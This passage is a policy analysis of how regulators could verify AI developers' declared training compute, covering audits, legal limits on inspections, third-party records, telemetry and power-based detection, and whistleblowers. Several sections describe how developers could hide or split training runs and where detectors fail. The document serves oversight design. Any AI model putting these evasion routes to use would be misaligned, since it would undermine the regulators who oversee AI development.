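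The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They cover false answers and refused access as well as breaches of the main duties, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading reply. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which addresses cases where a developer would rather pay a fine and keep the product.

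### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework, release information about each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

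Nothing in this list requires a developer to tell the state how much compute it used. Only developers above the 10^26 threshold must comply, and each developer privately decides whether it meets it. If a developer wrongly concludes that it falls below the threshold, the state receives no framework, no report and no compute figure to check. The attorney general could still investigate, but only after learning of the model from another source. For a compute regulator, this is a larger gap than the low penalty, and a legislature could close it by requiring developers to file a signed estimate of the compute they used.

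New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration gives the state a list of companies to question, which California lacks, but the list omits companies that fail to register.

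Neither law requires an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits. Utah's HB 286 would also have applied above 10^26 operations. It had a 15-day limit for incident reports but no duty to file compute figures. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Some of these laws and bills protect employees who report breaches.

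| | Trigger | What the developer files | Highest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule | A run above 10^26, or a very large cluster | Quarterly notices and answers to questions | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A model's total above 10^25 | Notice with the compute figure, then documents on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
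| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model information, risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A model above 10^26 | Registration, safety framework and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### What an audit of compute would examine

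An audit is a stronger check than a demand for documents because the auditor chooses what to look at. In a useful audit, the auditor would start with a list of every chip the company controls or rents, including those held by subsidiaries, and try to establish how each chip was used over time.

The main record is the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks. It shows who started each job, how many chips it used, and when it began and ended. Invoices and leases show how many chips there should be. A training program also saves periodic copies of the model, called checkpoints, so it can resume after a fault. Power readings show roughly how heavily the machines were used.

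Consider a company with 20,000 H100s. Over 90 days they provide 43.2 million chip-hours. The company's account might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 10 million |
| Serving customers | 25 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 4 million |
| Unexplained | 4.2 million |

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7.9 million chip-hours, so the unexplained time is too small to contain one. But the auditor should also test the largest entry. If that quarter's customer requests would have needed only 16 million chip-hours, the company reported 9 million more than they required, which is enough for a hidden run. Slow software or spare capacity for busy periods could also explain the difference, so the auditor would ask for the logs of the jobs involved.

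Auditors can use checkpoints as a second test of a declared compute figure. Suppose a company declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and the auditor finds a checkpoint of a dense model with 500 billion parameters. The checkpoint's step counter is at 800,000, and the training settings show 25 million tokens per step. The model has therefore processed 2 × 10^13 tokens, which means it used 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula in the Commission's guidelines. That is more than six times the declared figure, a gap too large to be explained by any reasonable margin of error.

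Power readings are better for detecting undeclared chips than for detecting misreported uses. A site that declares 14,000 chips should draw about 20 MW, on the earlier assumption of 1.4 kW per chip. If it draws 28 MW, it may contain 6,000 more. But the readings would barely change if the company falsely reported training as customer service, because both can keep the chips busy.

Someone who falsifies one of these records has to make the others match. Many schedulers number jobs in sequence, so a deleted job leaves a gap, and a renamed job may still have checkpoints in storage under its old name. Engineers discuss large runs in messages, and failures leave repair tickets. Someone with enough access could alter or remove much of this, particularly before an announced visit, so the auditor should copy data directly from the systems rather than accept a spreadsheet prepared by the company.

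Unannounced samples help because large runs last a long time. If a hidden run is active on a quarter of the days in a year, for example for 90 days without pause, the chance of missing it on eight randomly chosen days is 0.75^8, or about 10 per cent. This assumes that the auditor accounts for every chip on each day sampled. To do so, the auditor needs either live access to the scheduler or copies of its logs that the company cannot rewrite.

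The law has to secure these conditions in advance. It should specify which records companies must keep and for how long, since a company may delete detailed logs within weeks. It should let the auditor examine rented chips and foreign subsidiaries. It should also decide who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether adverse findings go straight to the regulator. If the audit clause covers only safety procedures, a company could pass its audit while reporting a false compute total.

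### Auditors inside the laboratories

Inspectors with continuous access have advantages over those who visit once a year. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank, Koonin (2026) sees merit in an approach modelled on bank examiners. Laboratories would keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which would have confidential and continuous access and could require fixes before a problem became a public crisis. He warns that documentation duties can become a show of compliance.

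Koonin doubts that such supervision can control AI development in general. Banks depend on charters, deposit insurance and the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory could escape its supervisor by moving abroad or releasing its model openly. He also argues that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. These are serious objections to global control, but they are weaker against a domestic threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training a dense model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. Moving 37,000 chips and the people who run them is also slower and more visible than opening a cloud account. Koonin accepts that oversight can create transparency and accountability within a jurisdiction.

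The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would be closer to the work than any outside regulator. But the companies grant this access voluntarily, and it gives evaluators no legal power to demand scheduler logs or a list of chips. An evaluator invited to test a model for dangerous abilities may never see the records of other runs. If the company refuses a request, the evaluator can complain or leave.

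The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September has the same limitation. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), so the auditor cannot compel a company to open its compute records. A company could contract its auditor to check those records, and a legislature could later require such contracts. Until one of them does, these arrangements may produce better evidence about safety without producing a verified total of FLOP.

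### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches and seizures. Its limits on demands for documents are much looser than its limits on physical inspections.

The leading case on information demands is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency can demand information without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite, and relevant to its inquiry. A company can challenge a demand in court before complying, but it will usually lose if the agency has drafted the demand carefully. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a company cannot withhold its records on that ground. Individual managers can still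 invoke the privilege when asked to testify.

An agency with authority over AI developers could therefore demand a year of scheduler logs and a signed compute calculation without suspecting a violation. Congress or a state legislature must first give it that authority, and Congress has not done so.

Entering a building is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor could turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. An agency can obtain a warrant for this kind of inspection without evidence of a crime, by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan, such as random selection or visiting all large facilities in turn. This is a modest burden for a regulator of a few dozen data centres, and a judge can grant the warrant without first telling the company.

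Some industries have less protection against inspection because government already regulates them closely. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions for inspecting such businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to serve it, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion clearly enough to substitute for a warrant. The Court has applied this exception sparingly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries, and it refused to add hotels.

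AI training probably does not qualify as a closely regulated industry in 2026, with no federal licence and only a few recent state laws, but it might later. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an industry need not have a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry whose dangers could justify warrantless inspections. Frontier training would plausibly qualify under a licensing statute with defined inspection rules, but the case would be much weaker under a bare reporting threshold.

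The law is less settled when an agency demands all of a company's data on an ongoing basis. *Patel* struck down an ordinance that let police see hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that required Airbnb and similar platforms to hand over detailed listing data every month. The judge considered the scale of the demand and the absence of individual suspicion, and did not accept that the city could avoid the Fourth Amendment by making the demand routine.

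Other cases favour the regulator. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that require banks to report cash transactions above a set amount. A compute threshold is similar, since a company would have to report only a few very large runs.

### If the chips did the reporting

A law could require each AI chip to send the regulator a signed count of its operations every hour. No court has ruled on such a law, but in 2016 a US federal appeals court upheld a rule that requires a comparable device in commercial trucks. These electronic logging devices connect to the engine and automatically record driving time, replacing paper logs that drivers could falsify. The court held that even if the rule amounted to a search, it was reasonable, because trucking is closely regulated and the rule limited the use of the data.

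The truck rule is a close parallel to metering AI compute. Trucking regulators also had a legal limit and paper records that the regulated people kept themselves. But AI training lacks the long-established regulatory system that trucking had. The truck rule also followed decades of experience with false logs, whereas nobody has yet caught a developer falsifying its compute total. A legislature would therefore have less evidence that meters are necessary.

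A second comparison is the household electricity meter. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the appeals court that had upheld the truck rule considered meters that recorded usage every fifteen minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search, because they could reveal what happens inside a home. It found the search reasonable because the city was running a utility, not looking for crimes. The court warned that the result could change if the city shortened the intervals or gave police easier access.

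A company's data centre deserves less privacy than a home, but a stream of chip readings could reveal trade secrets, such as when a new model began training and how well the software uses the hardware. If the operator rents out its chips, the readings could also expose its customers. Frequent detailed reports are therefore the most vulnerable design. A safer one would keep the count on the chip or at the site and let the regulator demand it after giving the owner a chance to object. The chip could instead send a signal only when the total for a connected group crossed a threshold, much as banks report large cash transactions.

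The government would also have to explain why an ordinary demand for records was not enough. A company can challenge a subpoena before answering it, but it cannot easily challenge a transmission that has already happened. This problem is smaller if a statute specifies exactly what the chip sends and courts can review the rule before the chips go on sale. A licence that shuts the chip down raises further due process questions, because the owner loses the use of its property before a hearing.

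These limits narrow the legal advantage of hardware. Under the Constitution, a regulator can already demand scheduler logs with little justification, and could probably impose a metering rule that collects limited data and has clear safeguards. But constantly collecting detailed readings from every chip would invite a lawsuit that could delay the whole scheme.

### What the company knows, and when it reports

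A company can report only what it knows, and the deadline usually starts when it finds out. Better subpoenas do not remove this weakness. An incident involving OpenAI and an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long reporting can take. The portal was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

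A rule with a 15-day deadline, like California's, would not have applied to most of that delay, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its systems badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring monitoring and by asking in each case when the company should have known about the incident. An auditor who reads the monitoring records can also check whether an earlier warning went unread.

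Companies are more likely to know about their compute use than about incidents, which makes compute easier to report. A company may take weeks to notice what its software did on someone else's website, but it is very unlikely to overlook 37,000 chips running for three months, or the bill for them. It may miscount slightly, or fail to add later fine-tuning to the original run. But it could not plausibly claim to have missed a large run, so the main risk lies in what it chooses to disclose and when.

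A chip that reports its own count would take some of that choice away. It would not have detected the Medicare access, because a count of operations does not record where a program connects. Nor would it help if the only delay came from a quarterly reporting deadline, which a legislature could shorten to a week at little cost. When the company's own account is in doubt, the regulator's cheapest next step is usually to ask someone else who has a record of the same chips, money or electricity.

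## Checking a developer's figures against records held by others

If a regulator doubts a developer's reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an invoice from the company that rented out the chips is better evidence than a second report from the developer, which would probably repeat the number from the same spreadsheet. The developer did not write the invoice, so to sustain a false total it would have to persuade the rental company to falsify its accounts, or hope that nobody compares the two records.

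### What tax authorities have found

Tax authorities have good evidence on how much third-party records matter, because third parties report some income to them and only the taxpayer reports the rest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers, in which the tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. People had understated their income by about 0.3 per cent where an employer, bank or other third party had also reported it, and by roughly 40 per cent where the agency had only the taxpayer's word. The next year the agency sent randomly chosen people letters warning of a possible audit. The letters led people to report more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported.

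The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, reports a similar pattern in its projections for the 2022 tax year, which it extrapolated from audits of earlier years.

| What the agency receives besides the tax return | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full third-party reports, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Full third-party reports, no tax withheld | Interest and dividends | 6% |
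| Partial third-party reports | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits | 55% |

Neither source proves that reporting causes the whole difference. The Danish experiment randomized audits, not third-party reporting, and people who want to cheat may prefer work that leaves no records. Still, the gap is so large that third-party reports probably explain much of it.

Third-party records are a weaker check on compute than on wages. An employer reports the amount that the law taxes, while a cloud provider's bill shows chip-hours, which the regulator must convert to FLOP using an uncertain utilisation rate. Tax agencies receive third-party reports on nearly everyone and match them by computer, whereas a compute regulator would usually have to ask for each record. An employer that deducts wages from its taxable profit has no reason to understate them. A cloud provider may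 have a reason to understate a customer's use, because it may depend on a few very large customers and may own part of one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic.

The tax figures are also averages over thousands of people. A tax agency can tolerate 1 per cent of wages going unreported, but a compute regulator supervises perhaps a few dozen developers, and one hidden run could be what the law was meant to prevent.

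### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | How a regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage data | Cloud providers | A demand to the provider, or a standing duty to report large customers |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud providers | The same, once the law requires the checks |
| Chip sales | Chip companies, server makers, resellers and customs | A demand to the seller, or a request to customs |
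| Electricity use | Utilities and grid operators | A demand to the utility, or a request to the agency that oversees it |
| Building permits and satellite images | Local authorities and satellite companies | Public registers and commercial purchase |

A regulator needs statutory authority to demand records from any of these companies, just as it does to demand them from the developer. The legislature therefore has to name these companies in the law, since a power to question "developers" may not cover a utility.

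### Cloud bills and identity checks

Cloud providers hold the most useful of these records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can determine the type of a computing job and the amount of compute it used from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), providers have records of the orders they bill for and monitor the traffic between machines, the data entering and leaving, and the energy used. Some also log how busy each chip is. Providers do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

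*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. Providers can do this without looking at what the customer runs. An H100 at its theoretical peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours and a run of 10^26 at least 28 million. These minimums are about half as large if the whole run could use the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic. A customer billed for a total of 1 million H100-hours therefore cannot have crossed either threshold on those machines.

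Bills are less useful for checking a large customer. An invoice for eight million chip-hours would look the same whether the customer had done one run of 10^25 FLOP or forty smaller experiments. To tell which, the regulator would need the developer's job logs, but it would know from the invoice to ask for them.

Bills also have to be linked to a person or company. The model is the financial industry's know-your-customer rules, which make banks verify who their clients are. Providers already hold names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, according to Seferis and Fist. Ansari describes a fuller check that would also record who ultimately owns the customer, its key staff and the stated purpose of the work. President Biden's 2023 order required identity checks only for foreign customers, which would not help a regulator find a domestic developer that rents chips under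 another name.

Even a full identity check can fail. One owner can set up several companies with different directors, each with genuine papers. Payment records may expose the common owner, because somebody has to supply the tens of millions of dollars that a large run costs. If a reseller rents chips in bulk and sublets them, the provider's records will show the reseller instead of the real user, so the duty to check has to apply to resellers too.

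### Chip sales, electricity and buildings

Sales records show how much hardware a company should have. Suppose that sellers report delivering 60,000 chips to a developer over three years. The developer declares 48,000 at its own sites, documents the resale of 5,000 and proves that it scrapped 2,000. That leaves 5,000 unaccounted for, enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs about 3,700 H100s. The regulator can ask where the missing chips are, although the developer's inventory alone would not have revealed the gap.

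Public information is enough to trace most advanced AI chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines the question for international agreements, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. If those 3.4 million were about as fast as H100s, they could perform around 90 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Epoch AI could not compel anyone to answer, so a domestic regulator that demanded sales ledgers should do much better, at least for chips sold within its territory.

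Sales records become less reliable after the first sale, when chips pass through brokers or a customer leases them out. Companies such as Google also design AI chips for their own use, so there may be no sale to record. The manufacturer would know how many chips it delivered, but almost all advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which most domestic subpoenas can't reach. Customs records would then be easier to get. Location checks built into the chip could show where a missing chip went, but they are themselves a hardware mechanism.

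Electricity records can reveal an undeclared site. A 10^26 run on H100s draws about 51 MW for 90 days, and a utility will know which customer is paying for it. An inspector could use the utility's list of large customers to decide whom to visit, but could not tell from the size of a load what it is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW, and that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. A site with its own gas turbines may not appear on the list, but the fuel supplier and the authority that issued the emissions permit would have relevant records.

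Satellite images can help find such sites, and permits can help explain what they are. A large data centre needs unusual cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 MW of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so such a site stands out. In one test they cite, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

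This 10 MW limit falls between the power needs of training runs at the two legal thresholds. A dedicated site for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be visible, since it would draw 51 MW with H100s or 29 MW with newer chips. A site for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would draw 5 MW or less and probably go unnoticed. Running more slowly could help a developer hide the larger run too, since newer chips could complete it in 270 days at just under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that deliberate concealment could hide even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end difficult.

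Planning files may give a building's floor area, electrical capacity and number of backup generators before construction is finished. They describe the building as proposed, and the applicant may be a property company that does not name its tenant. Neither a permit nor a photograph shows what the chips inside are computing.

### Recognising training by its pattern

Records of chip use are more useful if a provider can tell training from other work. The 95 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier, which Ansari takes from Heim and colleagues, is based on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. The figure seems to come originally from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which sorted labelled jobs from the cluster by type of neural network. Its best models were right slightly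 more than 95 per cent of the time. But identifying the network behind a known AI job is a different task from finding a training run that someone has labelled as customer service. Seferis and Fist also caution that public datasets of this kind do not represent frontier training.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which they describe as the first systematic attempt to test such software against evasion, a test Ansari had noted was missing. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the software to recognise them. Their dataset grew to 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 of disguised training.

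The software classified 98.2 per cent of cases correctly. To imitate an evader with a new trick, Rahman and Tajdari withheld each of 20 families of disguise in turn and tested the software on the withheld family. On average it recognised 92 per cent, but accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. An evader who found one of the best disguises would have a fair chance of escaping this check. The largest tests used eight chips, so they do not show how the software would perform on a run across thousands.

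False alarms are also a problem. In the basic test, the software flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that were not training. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training, the software would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three flags in four would be mistaken. Checking only customers who use millions of chip-hours would leave few enough flags for an inspector to follow up.

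### Splitting one run among several providers

Ansari cites an example from the research organisation RAND of how a developer could exploit reporting by individual providers. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. At the useful H100 speed assumed earlier, each run would need about 7,900 chip-hours, or 330 chips for a day, which is not an unusual order.

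BLOOM is far below the current legal thresholds, but the example also works with numbers a hundred times larger. A developer could divide a run of 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP into 58 parts of 10^24 FLOP, each needing about 3,300 chips for ten days, and place seven or eight parts with each of eight cloud providers. Even a provider that added up everything the customer bought would see at most 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while the total would be nearly six times the European threshold. The developer would have the same reporting duty in Europe as without the split, but no single outsider could contradict a false report.

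If the eight providers sent their records to one regulator under a common customer number, the total would be obvious. The providers' traffic logs would confirm it, because when a developer trains a model in consecutive parts, each part has to start from the weights that the last one produced. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, this means moving at least two terabytes from one provider to the next, 57 times. The logs would show a large download at the end of one job and an upload of similar size at the start of the next.

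Seferis and Fist turn this idea into a procedure. Providers sort jobs by total compute, speed and traffic between machines, classing a job as training if it is high on all three measures and as possible training if it is high on any. The regulator then adds up the compute of each customer's consecutive jobs, along with simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and inspects any customer whose total is too high. For a legal threshold of 10^26, they suggest reporting jobs from 10^24 upwards. A developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than 100 parts to keep every part out of the reports.

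One argument for this method is that disguise does not defeat it, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the compute, speed and traffic that training needs. This is largely right about total compute, since the developer must still rent the chips. The regulator can therefore add up all of a customer's large jobs, whatever their apparent purpose, and ask for an explanation when the total is high. This works even if software sometimes fails to recognise training.

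The procedure's weak point is that it adds up jobs by customer, so 58 companies with no visible connection would produce 58 small totals. The regulator would then have to find the link in ownership records, payments or data traffic. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may hold for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but many more companies can supply the 1,500 newer chips that a run of 10^25 needs, and developers could easily avoid a pool that leaves those companies out.

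New training methods could also remove some of the traffic. Ordinary training shares updates among all the chips at every step. Seferis and Fist cite small experiments in which groups of chips needed about 500 times less communication, and Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model whose groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Without compression, a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would still send about 76 terabytes a day out of each site on that schedule, which providers would notice. But if developers learn to train parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end, this evidence would mostly disappear. Seferis and Fist accept that hardware attestation might then become necessary.

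The argument rests entirely on reasoning about what providers could record, and nobody has tried the procedure on real data from several providers. Seferis and Fist say that only part of the necessary sharing exists. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper on export controls from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes that the US government collect figures twice a year on how much compute cloud companies contract to each region, including use below the reporting threshold. These totals might reveal a trend, but they would not identify a split run because they are not linked to customers.

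### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud bill to check its figures against. Google is both a cloud provider and a developer, so when it trains a model on its own machines, its cloud records come from the firm under examination. In tax terms, these companies are closer to sole traders than to employees, though the 55 per cent misreporting rate can't be used to estimate how often they would cheat.

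Sellers, utilities, landlords and local authorities still hold records of the company's capacity. These records are enough to clear a small developer. A company with 2,000 H100s running at peak speed for a year could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could not have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on them in that time. For a large developer, such as the earlier example with 200,000 H100s, the maximum is far above either threshold, so outside records would only confirm that it could have broken the rule.

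Electricity bills would not establish whether a developer had hidden a training run. A site with 200,000 H100s draws about 280 MW. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would account for 51 MW of that and one of 10^25 FLOP for about 5 MW, but labelling the run as other work on chips that would be busy anyway hardly changes the total. The utility's readings might show that demand stays flat at night, when fewer customers are awake, but companies also use those hours for legitimate jobs that can wait.

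The regulator could use business customers' invoices to repeat, from outside the company, the auditor's check on how many chip-hours serving customers needed. The estimate would be rough because invoices don't cover free users or work for the company's own products. A large discrepancy could justify an audit of the job logs, but an excess of 5 MW at a 280 MW site would be too small to detect this way.

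A faster electricity meter might detect AI training that a monthly bill cannot reveal. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the power drawn by the building rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The software needs at least two readings a second. A utility meter that records every 15 minutes is too slow, so the regulator would have to install its own. The new meter would sit on the building's power cable, outside the operator's control, and would work with chips of any age.

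In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the software. It varied the amount of work per cycle to an extreme degree, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training experiments, this method also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

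These figures come from a model of a data centre, not measurements of a real one. The main job in the model takes 90 per cent of the power used for AI, far more than a small run hidden in a big site would take. In the model, power falls by about 30 per cent of its peak during each pause. A 51 MW run would therefore cause a swing of at most 15 MW, around 5 per cent of the load at the 280 MW site. A 5 MW run would cause a swing of 1.5 MW, or 0.5 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that their method can detect a signal this faint among other work. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the site's demand could weaken the signal further, and operators may install such equipment simply to protect the grid.

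Regulators could put a power meter on each hall or row of machines, where a given training run would be a larger share of the load. But a company that openly trains several models would produce several rhythms in the load, and the meter would not show which models it had declared or how many operations each had used. Other repetitive work with a similar cycle would also trigger the alarm.

Software that reads the chips' counters would give more detail, but when a company owns the data centre, those readings pass through its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer cannot alter the readings, but say that an operator could switch them off or replace them with false ones unless a hardware mechanism prevents it. Without such protection, a regulator that suspects a mislabelled run inside a large site must rely on the company's internal records and the people who scheduled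 the job.

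## Whistleblowers and insiders who hide a training run

The engineers who schedule a job know whether it is training a model or serving customers, even if the log mislabels it. One argument that domestic regulation doesn't need hardware mechanisms is therefore that a large hidden training run involves many people, and one of them will talk. Whether this is true depends on how many people know about the breach, how likely each is to report it, and whether they decide independently.

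### The arithmetic of someone talking

Suppose n people know of a breach, and each has the same chance q of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 200 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is 10 per cent. The values of q in the table are illustrative and were not measured.

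| Chance that each person reports | 20 people know | 200 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% | Almost 100% |

These chances do not have to be high to deter cheating. In the earlier example, with a $600 million fine and a $50 million gain from cheating, the regulator needed to catch just over 8 per cent of breaches. That would take 18 people who know about the run at q = 0.5 per cent, or 87 at q = 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that a report leads to proof and a fine, which depends on the agency that receives the report.

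### Who would know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who build and maintain the data centres.

But many people who know about a training run may not know that the company hid it from the regulator. An engineer who spends three months on a model may assume that the legal department filed the notice. Perhaps 20 executives, lawyers and managers would know that nobody had. If the company declares a false total, the number of people who could report it is also closer to 20 than to 287, unless the engineers can see the declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read their employer's declarations in confidence, or asking employees for facts that can be checked against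 them. If all 287 contributors could compare the declaration with their own work, the chance of a report at q = 0.5 per cent would rise from 10 to 76 per cent. This needs no new hardware, only a rule that companies must show the notice to the staff who worked on the model.

How a developer hides a training run also affects how many people witness it. A developer might spread a run over hundreds of small sites connected by the internet, to avoid owning a cluster that attracts attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that this needs a much larger workforce to buy, install and repair equipment, and that any of these workers could report it. A small team inside one secure building could in principle carry out a centralised run. The paper rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states, because one country's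 programme cannot easily reach insiders in another state's operation. That weakness matters much less for a domestic rule. However, a technician who installs eight chips in a rented office may not know that they are part of a regulated run.

### Why people do not decide independently

The formula assumes that each employee's chance of reporting is independent, but people in a real company face the same pressures. Colleagues who joined because they believe in the project tend to share a loyalty to it. Much of their pay is in shares, so a scandal that cuts the company's value costs the person who reports and all of their friends money. Managers can also divide the work so that few people see the whole.

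Contracts can also discourage employees from reporting. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Such an agreement does not make it unlawful to report a crime to a regulator, but an employee may not know that.

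The chance of a first report can be much lower if employees' decisions to report are linked. Suppose that in nine companies out of ten the culture stops anyone from reporting, while in the tenth each person has a 5 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5 per cent. If 200 people know about the run, the tenth company is almost certain to be exposed, but the overall chance of exposure is 10 per cent instead of 63. Adding another 300 witnesses hardly raises it. Companies that hide runs probably also have more loyal staff than most, since a manager who doubts the staff's loyalty has a good reason not to try. Once an investigation starts, though, linked decisions can help the regulator, because employees may hurry to cooperate before their colleagues do.

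Random chip inspections avoid the problem that a company decides which employees know about a training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring compute, has an inspector check a random sample of chips for saved copies of a model's weights. The sample is large enough to give a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, of catching a run that breaks the rule. The inspector can rely on that probability because the company does not control which chips are sampled.

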